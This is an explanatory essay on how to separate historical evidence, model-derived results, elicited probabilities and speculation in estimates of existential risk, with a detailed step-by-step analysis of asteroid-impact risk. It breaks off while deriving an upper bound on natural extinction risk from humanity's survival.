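# Telling historical evidence, model results and speculation apart in arguments about existential risk

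## Three kinds of support for a claim about humanity's future

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The causes that researchers discuss include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Research on these dangers has grown over the past two decades, and a good deal of it tries to put numbers on them. Here are three of its results:

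- In any given year, the chance that natural causes drive humanity extinct is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.
- A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people.
- The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century is about 1 in 10.

The sentences look alike but rest on different kinds of support. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derived the yearly bound from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The death toll, which ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites in a review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*, comes from computer simulations of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate and harvests. The figure for AI is the judgement of one philosopher, Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable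 to regard Ord's numbers as partly guesswork. Ord had no evidence about AI comparable to the fossil record he used for natural extinction. Since he also co-wrote the 2019 paper, the difference between the two estimates is hardly one of care or ability.

### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's commonly used definition of existential risk covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A fire that burns the only copies of a library's manuscripts is a closer analogy than a flood that shuts the library for a year, because the manuscripts can't be replaced. Some definitions also include the collapse of civilisation, which changes the risk estimates.

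A *base rate* is how often something has happened, per year or per case, in a stated set of past cases, called the *reference class*. If 50 of every 1,000 drivers in a city had an accident last year, the base rate is 5% and the reference class is the city's drivers. An insurer who learns that a customer is nineteen and owns a sports car will narrow the class and get a different rate for the same person. Using a past rate to forecast is *historical inference*, and it assumes that whatever produced the accidents is still at work.

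A *model* is a set of stated assumptions from which conclusions follow by calculation. For example, a mortgage calculator gives a figure for the last payment in 2050 that follows strictly from the interest rate the borrower entered, but the figure is correct only if that rate is. *Speculation* is a claim put forward as possibly true without known evidence that it is true. A passenger whose train stops in a tunnel is speculating if she wonders whether somebody has pulled the emergency brake, though she may well be right. An *elicited probability* is the number a person gives when asked how likely something is, as when a football supporter gives her team a 70% chance of winning on Saturday.

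### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists five meanings of probability and advises against looking for a single one. Arguments about extinction mostly use two of them. On the frequency reading, a probability reflects how often something happens over many repetitions, which suits coins and car accidents. On the degree-of-belief reading, also called subjective or Bayesian, it measures how confident somebody is. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports that the Bayesian reading dominates the study of existential risk, although researchers in public health more often think in frequencies. The coming century will happen only once, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 has to be a degree of belief.

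A classic way to give such a number meaning is through a bet. A person's degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow is 0.3 if she would be willing either to buy or to sell, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Her prices must be consistent with each other. Suppose she gives one horse a 10% chance of winning a race and another horse 5%, but gives only a 12% chance that one of the two wins. A bookmaker can then sell her the two separate tickets for 15p, buy the joint ticket from her for 12p, and keep 3p whatever the result. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and many take it to show that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability.

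Nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* mentions a man who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if it did. Consistency is also a weak test, since a person's beliefs can obey every rule of probability and still be crazy. Frank Ramsey, who developed the degree-of-belief interpretation in the 1920s, asked what more one could want. His example was a man who sees a yellow toadstool and infers that it is unwholesome. Ramsey answered that the best degree of belief for the man to have is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Degrees of belief can therefore be checked against frequencies where those exist. There is no such frequency for human extinction, so others can mainly check the reasons a person gives for her number.

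### Evidence about events that have never happened

It is tempting to go a step further and say that, since nobody has seen a human extinction, nobody has any evidence about one. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, took on that kind of inference with a harmless example, the chance that one person's vote decides a US presidential election. They split the event into two parts. The voter's state has to be tied without her, and the tied state has to be the one that settles the national result:

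P(vote decides) = P(state is tied) × P(state settles the election, given that it is tied)

To estimate the probability of a tie in a state, Gelman and colleagues take a forecast of its vote share, find the density of that forecast at exactly 50%, and divide by the number of voters. For example, in a state with four million voters, a bell-shaped forecast of 51% with a standard deviation of 2 points gives a tie a probability of roughly 1 in 230,000. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability is about 1 in a million. They then estimate the probability that a tied state would decide the election by rerunning the forecast for the other states, assuming this one is tied. The forecasts draw on ample data from earlier results, polls and the economy. In a close election such as that of 1992, the probability that a single vote is decisive is about 1 in 10 million, varying by about a factor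 of ten between states. Earlier theorists had in effect treated votes as coin flips, and Gelman and colleagues show that such models, which use no data, do not match the real uncertainty before an election.

The method works because a tied election is an ordinary election with an unusual count, and many past elections have come fairly close to a tie. Whether an unprecedented catastrophe has similar events on record depends on the catastrophe. Beard and colleagues describe two ways in which researchers look for them. Researchers may assume that small and large events of a kind follow one distribution of sizes, and extend the curve from the small events on record to large ones that nobody has seen. Or they may treat the unseen event as the result of a chain of events, each of which has occurred before. For instance, several estimates of the risk that influenza research starts a pandemic multiply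 the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure.

Near misses also help in estimating a risk. Suppose asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would then show no strikes about two times in three, and an analyst who counted only strikes would underestimate the danger. Records of asteroids that passed close by would let her correct her estimate.

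So there is evidence, but it can constrain estimates very loosely. Two of the influenza estimates used the same simple chain for the same risk but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Inductive, deductive and subjective estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on forecasts of AI extinction. As part of that argument, they say a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability.

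An *inductive* estimate comes from past observations, as in car insurance. The choice of reference class always depends to some extent on the analyst's intuition, but this causes more error in some cases than in others. For car accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor say, the choice of past data might shift the result by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that one could class Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

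A *deductive* estimate comes from a model that the forecaster has reason to trust. In their example, Sherlock Holmes announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching his man is exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and he is unsure only which one. A *subjective* estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, offered when she has neither a reference class nor a theory to support it.

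Inductive estimates are historical inferences, and deductive estimates are results derived from models. Subjective estimates are elicited probabilities, which are not necessarily speculation, because the term describes how a view was reported and not its basis. The football supporter's 70% may come from the last ten meetings of the two sides, from a statistician's model that she read about, or from loyalty. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, even though the forecaster doesn't have to explain it. We can therefore judge little about a subjective estimate's quality until we know its basis.

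Asking experts for their reasons is sometimes enough to reveal the assumption behind a claim. David Manheim interviewed infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and at first they disputed that this could ever happen. According to Beard and colleagues, he then pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them think through what properties the disease would need. Only one still held that it was impossible, because they believed public health measures would always be sufficient to prevent such a pandemic. Other people can examine that assumption, which the expert's initial denial had left unstated.

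Other estimates may have little evidence behind them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, the same as Ord's figure, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk considers it likely that the models echo their training data, including published expert polls, so their agreement should not be counted as 241 separate pieces of evidence. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

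The division also blurs because history and models often support a claim together. For asteroids, researchers estimate the frequency of impacts from thousands of small ones, and use physics to calculate how much energy an impact would need for its dust to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a combination of inductive and deductive estimation, which is possible because the system is purely physical. The survival bound is also mixed, though less visibly, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rely on both fossils and the assumption that natural dangers are no greater now than they were for our ancestors. Giving such an argument a single label would hide part of what it depends on.

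### A survey of the numbers in use before 2020

Beard and colleagues studied the methods behind published figures. They collected 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods into four groups.

*Analytical* approaches use almost no evidence about particular dangers. The best known is the doomsday argument, which assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in human history. On that assumption, there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last fortieth. The 200,000 years so far would then make up at least thirty-nine fortieths of the whole, and no more than about 5,100 years would remain. Another version gives a 20% chance that humanity does not survive the next century.

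*Modelling* approaches range from the simple extrapolations and chains described above to adaptations of large existing models, such as those of climate science. Between these are fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it) and Bayesian networks (which also allow the faults to influence one another). *Subjective* approaches use one person's opinion or the average of many people's. *Structured* approaches also start from opinion but try to improve it, for example by giving more weight to people with good track records, by having a panel exchange reasons and revise its answers over several rounds, or by letting people trade on a prediction market.

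The survey then informally assessed each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out, and utility is whether the results are useful for policy and for explaining the risk to others.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
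|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
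| Opinions weighted by record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The strongest methods are mostly the hardest to use, and at the time of the review nobody had applied Bayesian networks directly to existential risk. Of the 66 sources reviewed, 45% relied at least in part on the opinions of their authors or others, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. These included every source that discussed the threat from AI.

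Because of the words "at least in part", the 45% can include works that also contain a formal model, such as one AI source that had built a fault tree. Beard and colleagues don't object to expert opinion as such, which other sciences use successfully. They object that authors so rarely explained their reasoning or said how unsure they were, when doing so would have taken little effort.

These figures describe the literature before 2020, when the survey first appeared. The survey reported that no superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had tried to predict human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tournament in late 2022 in which superforecasters did, so quoting the 45% as the state of the field today would be a mistake.

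### The probability of what?

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the survey in the same year. His argument, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, is that a probability of existential catastrophe means little until one has fixed how severe an event must be to count. For any one cause it has two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event occurs) × P(harm reaches the threshold, given the event)

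Estimates of existential risk can depend heavily on whether the threshold is collapse or extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a large nuclear war in a century is 20%, the chance that such a war ends civilisation is 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone is 0.5%. The risk from nuclear war is then 5% for somebody who means collapse and 0.1% for somebody who means extinction, a fiftyfold difference even though they agree about every fact. Estimating the chance of war also requires different evidence from estimating its consequences. A record of crises and close calls helps in judging whether a war will break out, but history offers far less evidence about how the survivors of a global war would cope.

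Beard and colleagues included any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with collapse or extinction in their survey, though Baum takes its threshold to be the collapse of civilisation. They also warned that some of their sources do not consider severity at all, so their 67 figures do not all estimate the same thing. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is careful, but it also shifts between thresholds. He reports Ord's total of one in six as the chance of an existential catastrophe, describes the largest part of it as a one in ten chance of *extinction* from AI, and calls the total similar to a 2008 survey's 19% for extinction before 2100. He says at the outset that he may use the terms interchangeably, but a reader who quotes one of these numbers will probably leave that notice out.

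Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), replying to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment*, point out that the threshold itself can depend on values, because a term like "existential catastrophe" can be partly normative. Whether everyone is dead is a question of fact, but whether a populous, stable and unfree world has lost its potential for desirable development depends on what one thinks desirable. Two people with the same evidence and the same models could therefore disagree about whether to count that world's arrival in their totals for existential risk.

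## Splitting an argument into steps and labelling each one

Since a single label would hide the mixture of support behind most estimates of existential risk, it helps to take the argument apart first. The procedure has four parts, in this order:

1. Fix the outcome, how severe it must be, and the period. "Asteroids threaten civilisation" leaves all three vague. "An asteroid impact kills every human being before 2126" settles them.
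2. Write out every step that the conclusion needs, including any that the author left unstated. A step is necessary if the conclusion no longer follows once somebody crosses it out.
3. Label each step as historical inference, model-derived result, elicited probability or speculation. If two labels seem to fit, try splitting the step again.
4. Record for each step what people observed, what they assumed, and what finding would change it.

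Each label applies to a step rather than to the whole topic, because arguments about asteroids and arguments about AI can both contain careful measurements and guesses.

### Asteroids, step by step

Asteroid impact makes a good test, since it is the one existential risk that Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think researchers can estimate properly. If even this argument contains a judged number somewhere, others probably do too. For the claim that an asteroid kills everyone before 2126, the calculation has this form:

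P(extinction) = sum over all sizes of P(impact of that size) × P(extinction, given that impact)

Estimating the first factor requires a count of asteroids, a check on their orbits and a rate of impact. Estimating the second requires an account of how an impact affects the climate and whether anyone survives it.

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, with an estimated 50 still to find. It lists 11,373 wider than 140 metres, with about 14,000 still to find. The *Newsletter May 2026* of the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre gives a total of 41,608 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes.

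The known asteroids are observations and the missing ones are an inference, but even the count of 874 depends on an assumption about how reflective asteroids are. Telescopes that work in visible light record brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) combines brightness data from more than 15,000 asteroids with measurements of how reflective 428 of them are. It puts the total above 1 km at 830, give or take 60, so its central estimate for *all* such asteroids is lower than NASA's count of those already found. The most likely explanation is that the two sources convert brightness into size differently. Nesvorný and colleagues name reflectivity as the largest source of error they could assess.

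**The orbits.** None of the known kilometre-sized asteroids threatens the Earth in the next 100 years, according to *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023). This is a model-derived result, and a very good one, because the model is the physics of gravity and astronomers keep checking it against new positions. It becomes less certain further into the future, since after a few centuries an asteroid could be anywhere along its orbit. Today 40 of these asteroids have orbits that pass within about four times the Moon's distance of the Earth's orbit, but by the end of the millennium the number could be anywhere from 26 to 72. An argument about the year 3026 would need a different label for this step, which is one reason to fix the period before labelling.

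**The rate.** Nobody has recorded the impact of a kilometre-sized asteroid. Nesvorný and colleagues multiply the number of asteroids by the chance that any one of them hits the Earth, and get one such impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years, or roughly 1 in 6,000 per century. About a twentieth of these asteroids remain unfound. If they are as likely to hit as the rest, and the known ones will all miss, the risk for the coming century falls to something like 1 in 100,000. (This leaves out comets that arrive from the far edge of the solar system, which surveys cannot list in advance.)

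For other sizes, researchers rely on the size-frequency curve, which shows how often asteroids of each size strike. The curve can be checked at its lower end, where real impacts are common enough to count, but estimates there disagree. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) reports that estimates from fireballs, the bright trails of objects burning up in the atmosphere, have generally implied that a 10-metre object arrives every 2 to 3 years, while telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. A more recent simulation, *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon* (2026), produced five such impacts from near-Earth asteroids in 300 simulated years, or about one every 60 years, which is closer to the telescope estimate. Including comets that Jupiter controls might double the number of impacts, but that increase is based on a single simulated impact, scaled up nearly fivefold.

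A precise-looking result can depend on very few simulated events. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives an impact frequency for objects over 140 metres equivalent to one every 11,000 years. This comes from a simulation of five million objects, three of which hit the Earth. If two had hit, the interval would have been about 17,000 years, and if four had hit, about 8,000. Nesvorný and colleagues get 19,000 to 24,000 years for objects of the same sizes.

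There are almost no cases to count at the upper end. *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (Salotti, 2022) uses a standard curve that predicts five near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 km, and astronomers know of four. Extended to 100 km, the curve predicts a small fraction of one asteroid. Salotti also extrapolates from craters on the Moon and gets a 0.37 or 0.03 chance of a 100 km impact in the next billion years, depending on whose crater formula he uses.

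**The climate.** *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (Dai and Timmermann, 2025) used a detailed climate model to simulate the impact of an asteroid like Bennu, which is about half a kilometre wide. In the simulation with 400 million tons of dust in the stratosphere, the world cooled by 4°C, rainfall fell by 15%, and plant growth on land fell by as much as 36%. The cooling is a model result, but the amount of dust is an input to the model.

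Risk assessments covering all sizes of asteroid have used a much cruder standard curve for the share of humanity that a large impact would affect. In *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*, the NASA researchers Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2019) describe this curve as based entirely on assumptions, with no tie to specific physics. When they varied it, the energy at which global effects begin had the largest effect on the results. The estimated long-term risk, which comes mainly from large impacts, therefore depended heavily on a number based on expert judgement.

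An influential 1994 assessment by Chapman and Morrison put the threshold for killing at least a quarter of humanity at an impactor of about 1.5 km, with large uncertainty. A passage in the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives 3 km as the best estimate at that time. It also notes that impacts above the threshold account for about half of the expected deaths in the model it quotes, so the total depends on where the threshold is set.

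Narayanan and Kapoor think that physics and data from nuclear tests are enough to calculate the threshold at which an asteroid impact would cause a global catastrophe. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, disagrees. He argues that formulas scaled up from nuclear explosions work well only for impacts too small to disturb the global climate. Above that size, he writes, the calculation is impossible because nobody understands all the ways the damage would spread. He also doubts that there is a single threshold, since an impact in deep ocean might do little global harm, while the same object striking elsewhere could start vast fires. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* supports him with a model in which an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, landing at a random place, would have had only about a 13% chance of causing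 a mass extinction. Boslough's argument seems stronger, because the estimate rests on physics up to the impact but much less on physics after it.

The range is even wider for human extinction. Boslough notes that 5 km asteroids hit about every 30 million years, while mass extinctions are rarer, so most such impacts probably don't cause one. This is an inference from historical evidence, but it concerns species in general rather than humans, who depend on farming. Salotti thinks a 10 km impact would still leave safe places on Earth, and uses 100 km as his reference size for extinction. Boslough estimates that 10 km impacts happen once per 100 million years. Raising the threshold from 10 km to 100 km cuts the long-run rate by a factor of about 30 to 300, and there are no observations that show which threshold is right.

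**The survivors.** *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) surveyed the asteroid literature and found that it concentrates on physical and environmental effects, although researchers recognise the human consequences as a major unknown. The literature omits some possibilities, such as a government mistaking an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliating, for which nobody has a base rate.

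The record for the whole argument might look like this:

| Step | Label | Observed | Assumed | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% of asteroids over 1 km are known | Historical inference | Hundreds of detections | Reflectivity; what surveys miss | A large new infrared survey |
| None of these hits before 2126 | Model-derived | Repeated positions | Gravity and a few small forces | A revised orbit |
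| One impact over 1 km per 600,000 years or so | Model-derived | Numbers and orbits today | The population stays much the same | A new count or impact probability |
| The sky darkens and harvests fail | Model-derived | Volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests, old craters | Amount of dust and soot | Better physics of dust and fire |
| Nobody survives above a given size | Elicited probability | Past mass extinctions | That humans resemble other species, or differ in a stated way | Studies of food and shelter after an impact |
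| People make matters worse, for instance by starting a war | Speculation | Past false alarms | How governments would react | Evidence from exercises and real alerts |

The table uses all four labels, even though it covers the best-understood danger on the list. New surveys will improve the top rows, but they won't show how many people would survive an impact. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulates the Vera Rubin Observatory's survey, which would on its own find 91% of near-Earth objects over 1 km and 72% of those over 140 metres. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expects a planned NASA space telescope to raise the share found above 140 metres to about 76%. In February 2026 a NASA official put the share found so far at roughly 40%, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

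### Steps that are hard to label

An *analogy* looks like a historical inference with a single past case. If the new case differs from past cases more than they differ from each other, there is no reference class, and the similarity counts as evidence only as far as somebody can name a mechanism that the cases share. A nuclear explosion resembles a small asteroid's airburst because both send out a shock wave that follows the same physics. It doesn't resemble a global dust cloud in that way. An analogy belongs with the model results if its mechanism has been tested, and is otherwise speculation, however striking the likeness.

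*Extending a trend* is historical inference, but the record should state how far the trend is extended as well as the label. A trend that has run in a straight line for twenty years is a fair guide to the next five. Salotti's extrapolation from telescope data extends a curve to asteroids of 100 km, though the curve's author had not applied it above 20 or 30 km. Salotti warns that the result needs care.

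*Reconstructed data* describe past events that nobody witnessed or counted fully, so a model has to fill the gaps. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (Deam, Devillepoix and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,202 meteoroids that cameras filmed over ten years. It weights each one, because fast and heavy objects make brighter trails and some orbits cross the Earth's more often than others. Counts of craters on the Moon also need correcting, because debris from one large impact can dig many smaller craters, which a simple count would treat as separate impacts. The events are still historical, but the correction is a separate step and should have its own line in the record.

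The 13% chance of a mass extinction is a model-derived result, though it could be mistaken for historical evidence because it concerns an event 66 million years ago. It comes from a climate model run with soot loads from 20 million to 2,600 million tonnes, together with a judgement about how common fuel-rich rocks were.

*Models fitted to history* are hard to test against the data used to fit them. The asteroid model that Nesvorný and colleagues built on has 30 adjustable parameters, which they chose to match the detections of one survey, so a close match to that survey is weak evidence that the model is right. Fireball data were not used in the fitting and therefore provide a real test. For 10-metre asteroids, the model's impact rate was about four times lower than the fireball estimate that Nesvorný and colleagues used. They call this a problem and suggest that small asteroids may be darker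 than they assumed. The step is model-derived, but its record should list which data were used to fit the model and which could have contradicted it.

### How "outside view" came to mean almost anything

Labels become less useful when people use them too broadly. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how this happened to "outside view". The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class. For example, someone planning a project would ignore its details and ask how long similar projects had taken. Studies of forecasting, including Tetlock's, found that people often do better when they start this way, and the phrase came to sound rigorous.

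Kokotajlo then lists what he has heard people call an outside view. Besides reference classes, the list includes extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, averaging several methods by feel, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. By his estimate, only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. People used "inside view" just as broadly, and one well-known model of when transformative AI might arrive appears on both of his lists. His main complaint is that people justify the other methods with research that never tested them. For example, a person may suspect that her community exaggerates a danger and lower her estimate "on the outside view", even though she chose the size of the adjustment by intuition alone.

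He recommends naming the method instead of using either term. Among several objections in the comments on the essay, one reader said he had rarely met the confusion, since people usually mention which trend or which experts they mean, and it is easy to ask when they don't. He also thought that most of the items on the list, though not the averaging of several methods, were ways of reasoning from patterns without modelling what causes the event. People need a word for this kind of reasoning, he argued, because they tend to trust their own causal stories too much.

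His example was the claim, once common in debates about AI, that the latest systems were as intelligent as an insect. People inferred that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the brain. But writers in the 1990s had already made similar claims about earlier machines. A reader who grouped together all the clever people who had compared AI to an insect would have trusted the newest version of the claim less. Another suggestion was to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there are always several.

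Kokotajlo answered that he had nothing against most of the methods and wanted to discuss each on its merits. The broad term makes a poor label because the methods need different tests, though the commenters are probably right that it does little harm in conversation. A critic needs to check whether the cases in a reference class are alike, but for deference to experts, the critic needs to check the experts' record and where they got their view. A feeling that something is weird gives a critic very little to check.

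### Existing scales for grading evidence

The four labels describe the kind of support a step has, not the quality of that support. Historical evidence from a badly chosen reference class can give weaker support than a good model. Other fields have graded the quality of evidence for decades, and their schemes can be compared by applying each one to the same step, the claim that a 1.5 km asteroid would kill at least a quarter of humanity.

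The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood, set out in a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues. *Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. *Likelihood* expresses probability in words: "very likely" means at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high. For the asteroid step, where there is little evidence and the thresholds differ (1.5 and 3 km), they would report low confidence without giving a likelihood.

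GRADE, which many medical bodies use to assess evidence about treatments, has four levels of certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observation usually starts at "low". Assessors then lower the grade for faults such as bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, or indirectness, which means that the studies address a different question. Nuclear tests and volcanoes are very indirect evidence about asteroids, so this step would get "very low". Almost any claim about extinction would get the same grade, which limits GRADE's use for telling better arguments from worse ones, though its list of faults is still a useful prompt.

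Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out NUSAP in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first four describe a number and its error, and pedigree describes where the number came from, usually with scores from 0 to 4 on several criteria. In one widely used version, the score for empirical basis is 4 for a large sample of direct measurements, 2 for modelled or derived data, 1 for an educated guess and 0 for crude speculation. The 1.5 km threshold would get 1, or 2 from a generous assessor, while the count of large asteroids would get 3 or 4. Of the four schemes, NUSAP is the closest to labelling each step, because it grades individual inputs rather than the whole conclusion.

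Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for analysis by US intelligence agencies. It defines its own seven bands of likelihood and, like the IPCC, separates likelihood from confidence. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. They must also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements.

| Scheme | What it would record for the 1.5 km threshold | What it would leave out |
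|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Low confidence: limited evidence, low agreement | Which input is weak |
| GRADE | Very low certainty, mainly for indirectness | Differences among weak claims |
| NUSAP | 1.5 km, a wide spread, and a low pedigree score | How likely the whole conclusion is |
| ICD 203 | A judgement with low confidence, and its assumptions listed | A score that readers can compare across steps |

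The likelihood scales work poorly for extinction risks. The lowest IPCC band covers everything below 1%, and the lowest in ICD 203 runs from 1% to 5%. The IPCC would use the same words for a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in 100,000, although the first is 500 times as large.

The IPCC and American intelligence analysts assign different probabilities to the same terms. "Very likely" means 90% to 100% on the IPCC's scale and 80% to 95% on the analysts' scale. "Unlikely" means 0% to 33% on the IPCC's scale and 20% to 45% on the analysts'.

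People interpret the same probability terms differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described a 1951 report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries and found that they read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

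Printing a key elsewhere in the document does not solve this. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of presenting the terms in ICD 203 in an experiment with 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time without a key, and 66% of the time when the numbers were in brackets beside the words. A table one click away, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, brought no substantial improvement. Since readers still missed the intended range about a third of the time with the numbers in front of them, the safest practice is to give the number itself, with the basis for it in the same place.

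### Is an argument only as strong as its weakest step?

Once every step has a label and a grade, the conclusion of a chain in which each step is necessary can be graded no higher than the worst step. This is because two claims cannot both be true more often than either one is, so the whole chain is at most as probable as its least probable step. It can be much less probable. If five steps are each 90% likely, given the ones before, the conclusion is only 59% likely.

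People often mean the rule in another sense, in which "weakest" means worst supported rather than least probable. An impact before 2126 is very improbable, but the evidence for that is good. The badly supported step is whether anyone would survive. Suppose the chance of an impact by an object over 1 km wide is 1 in 100,000, and informed people put the chance of extinction after one anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. The combined probability then ranges from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 200,000. This 500-fold range comes entirely from the badly supported step, and a more precise estimate of the chance of impact would hardly narrow it.

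A precise final figure can make a rough assumption easy to miss. Salotti, for example, puts the chance of a giant comet hitting the Earth in the next hundred years at 2.2 × 10⁻¹². One factor in that figure is the number of giant comets now on orbits that cross the Earth's, which he estimates at 1.5 by assuming that all those that ever arrived are still there. He calls this estimate very approximate and gives reasons why it might be too high or too low, so the second digit of the final result has no support.

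A weak step matters less when the conclusion is an upper limit. The argument that the risk from asteroids is *at most* about 1 in 100,000 this century requires only that the surveys are right and that asteroids under 1 km cannot kill everyone. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* partly supports the second assumption, since it predicts regional damage from objects of 100 to 300 metres and global effects above 1 km. The argument still holds without the climate model or the extinction threshold, so by the test in the procedure neither is a necessary step. An upper limit can therefore be well supported even when the best estimate of the same risk is very poorly supported.

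The rule fails when separate arguments lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two independent pieces of evidence are each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Either one alone raises the probability to 75%, and together they raise it to 90%. If we graded the conclusion by its weakest argument, adding a modest argument to a good one would lower the grade, even though it makes the conclusion more likely.

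Two arguments that agree give stronger support to a conclusion if they are independent. One of Salotti's crater estimates and his extrapolation from telescope data both give about 0.03 giant impacts per billion years, and he finds the agreement remarkable. The craters and the telescopes are separate sources, which counts in its favour. But both results extend a curve far beyond the cases it is based on, and the other crater formula gives a figure ten times higher. When two arguments share a doubtful assumption, both depend on it, so the weakest-step rule applies to that assumption.

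## What humanity's long survival shows

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together using little more than the age of our species, whereas a limit on the risk from asteroids alone requires a survey of asteroids. They took this approach because even a careful sum of the risks from known hazards leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of.

### Deriving the bound

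Suppose that natural causes have the same chance of ending the species in every year, and call this yearly rate μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so our species has lasted roughly 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, compared with 99.8% if it were 1 in 100 million a year. A rate as high as 1 in 10,000 is therefore very hard to believe.

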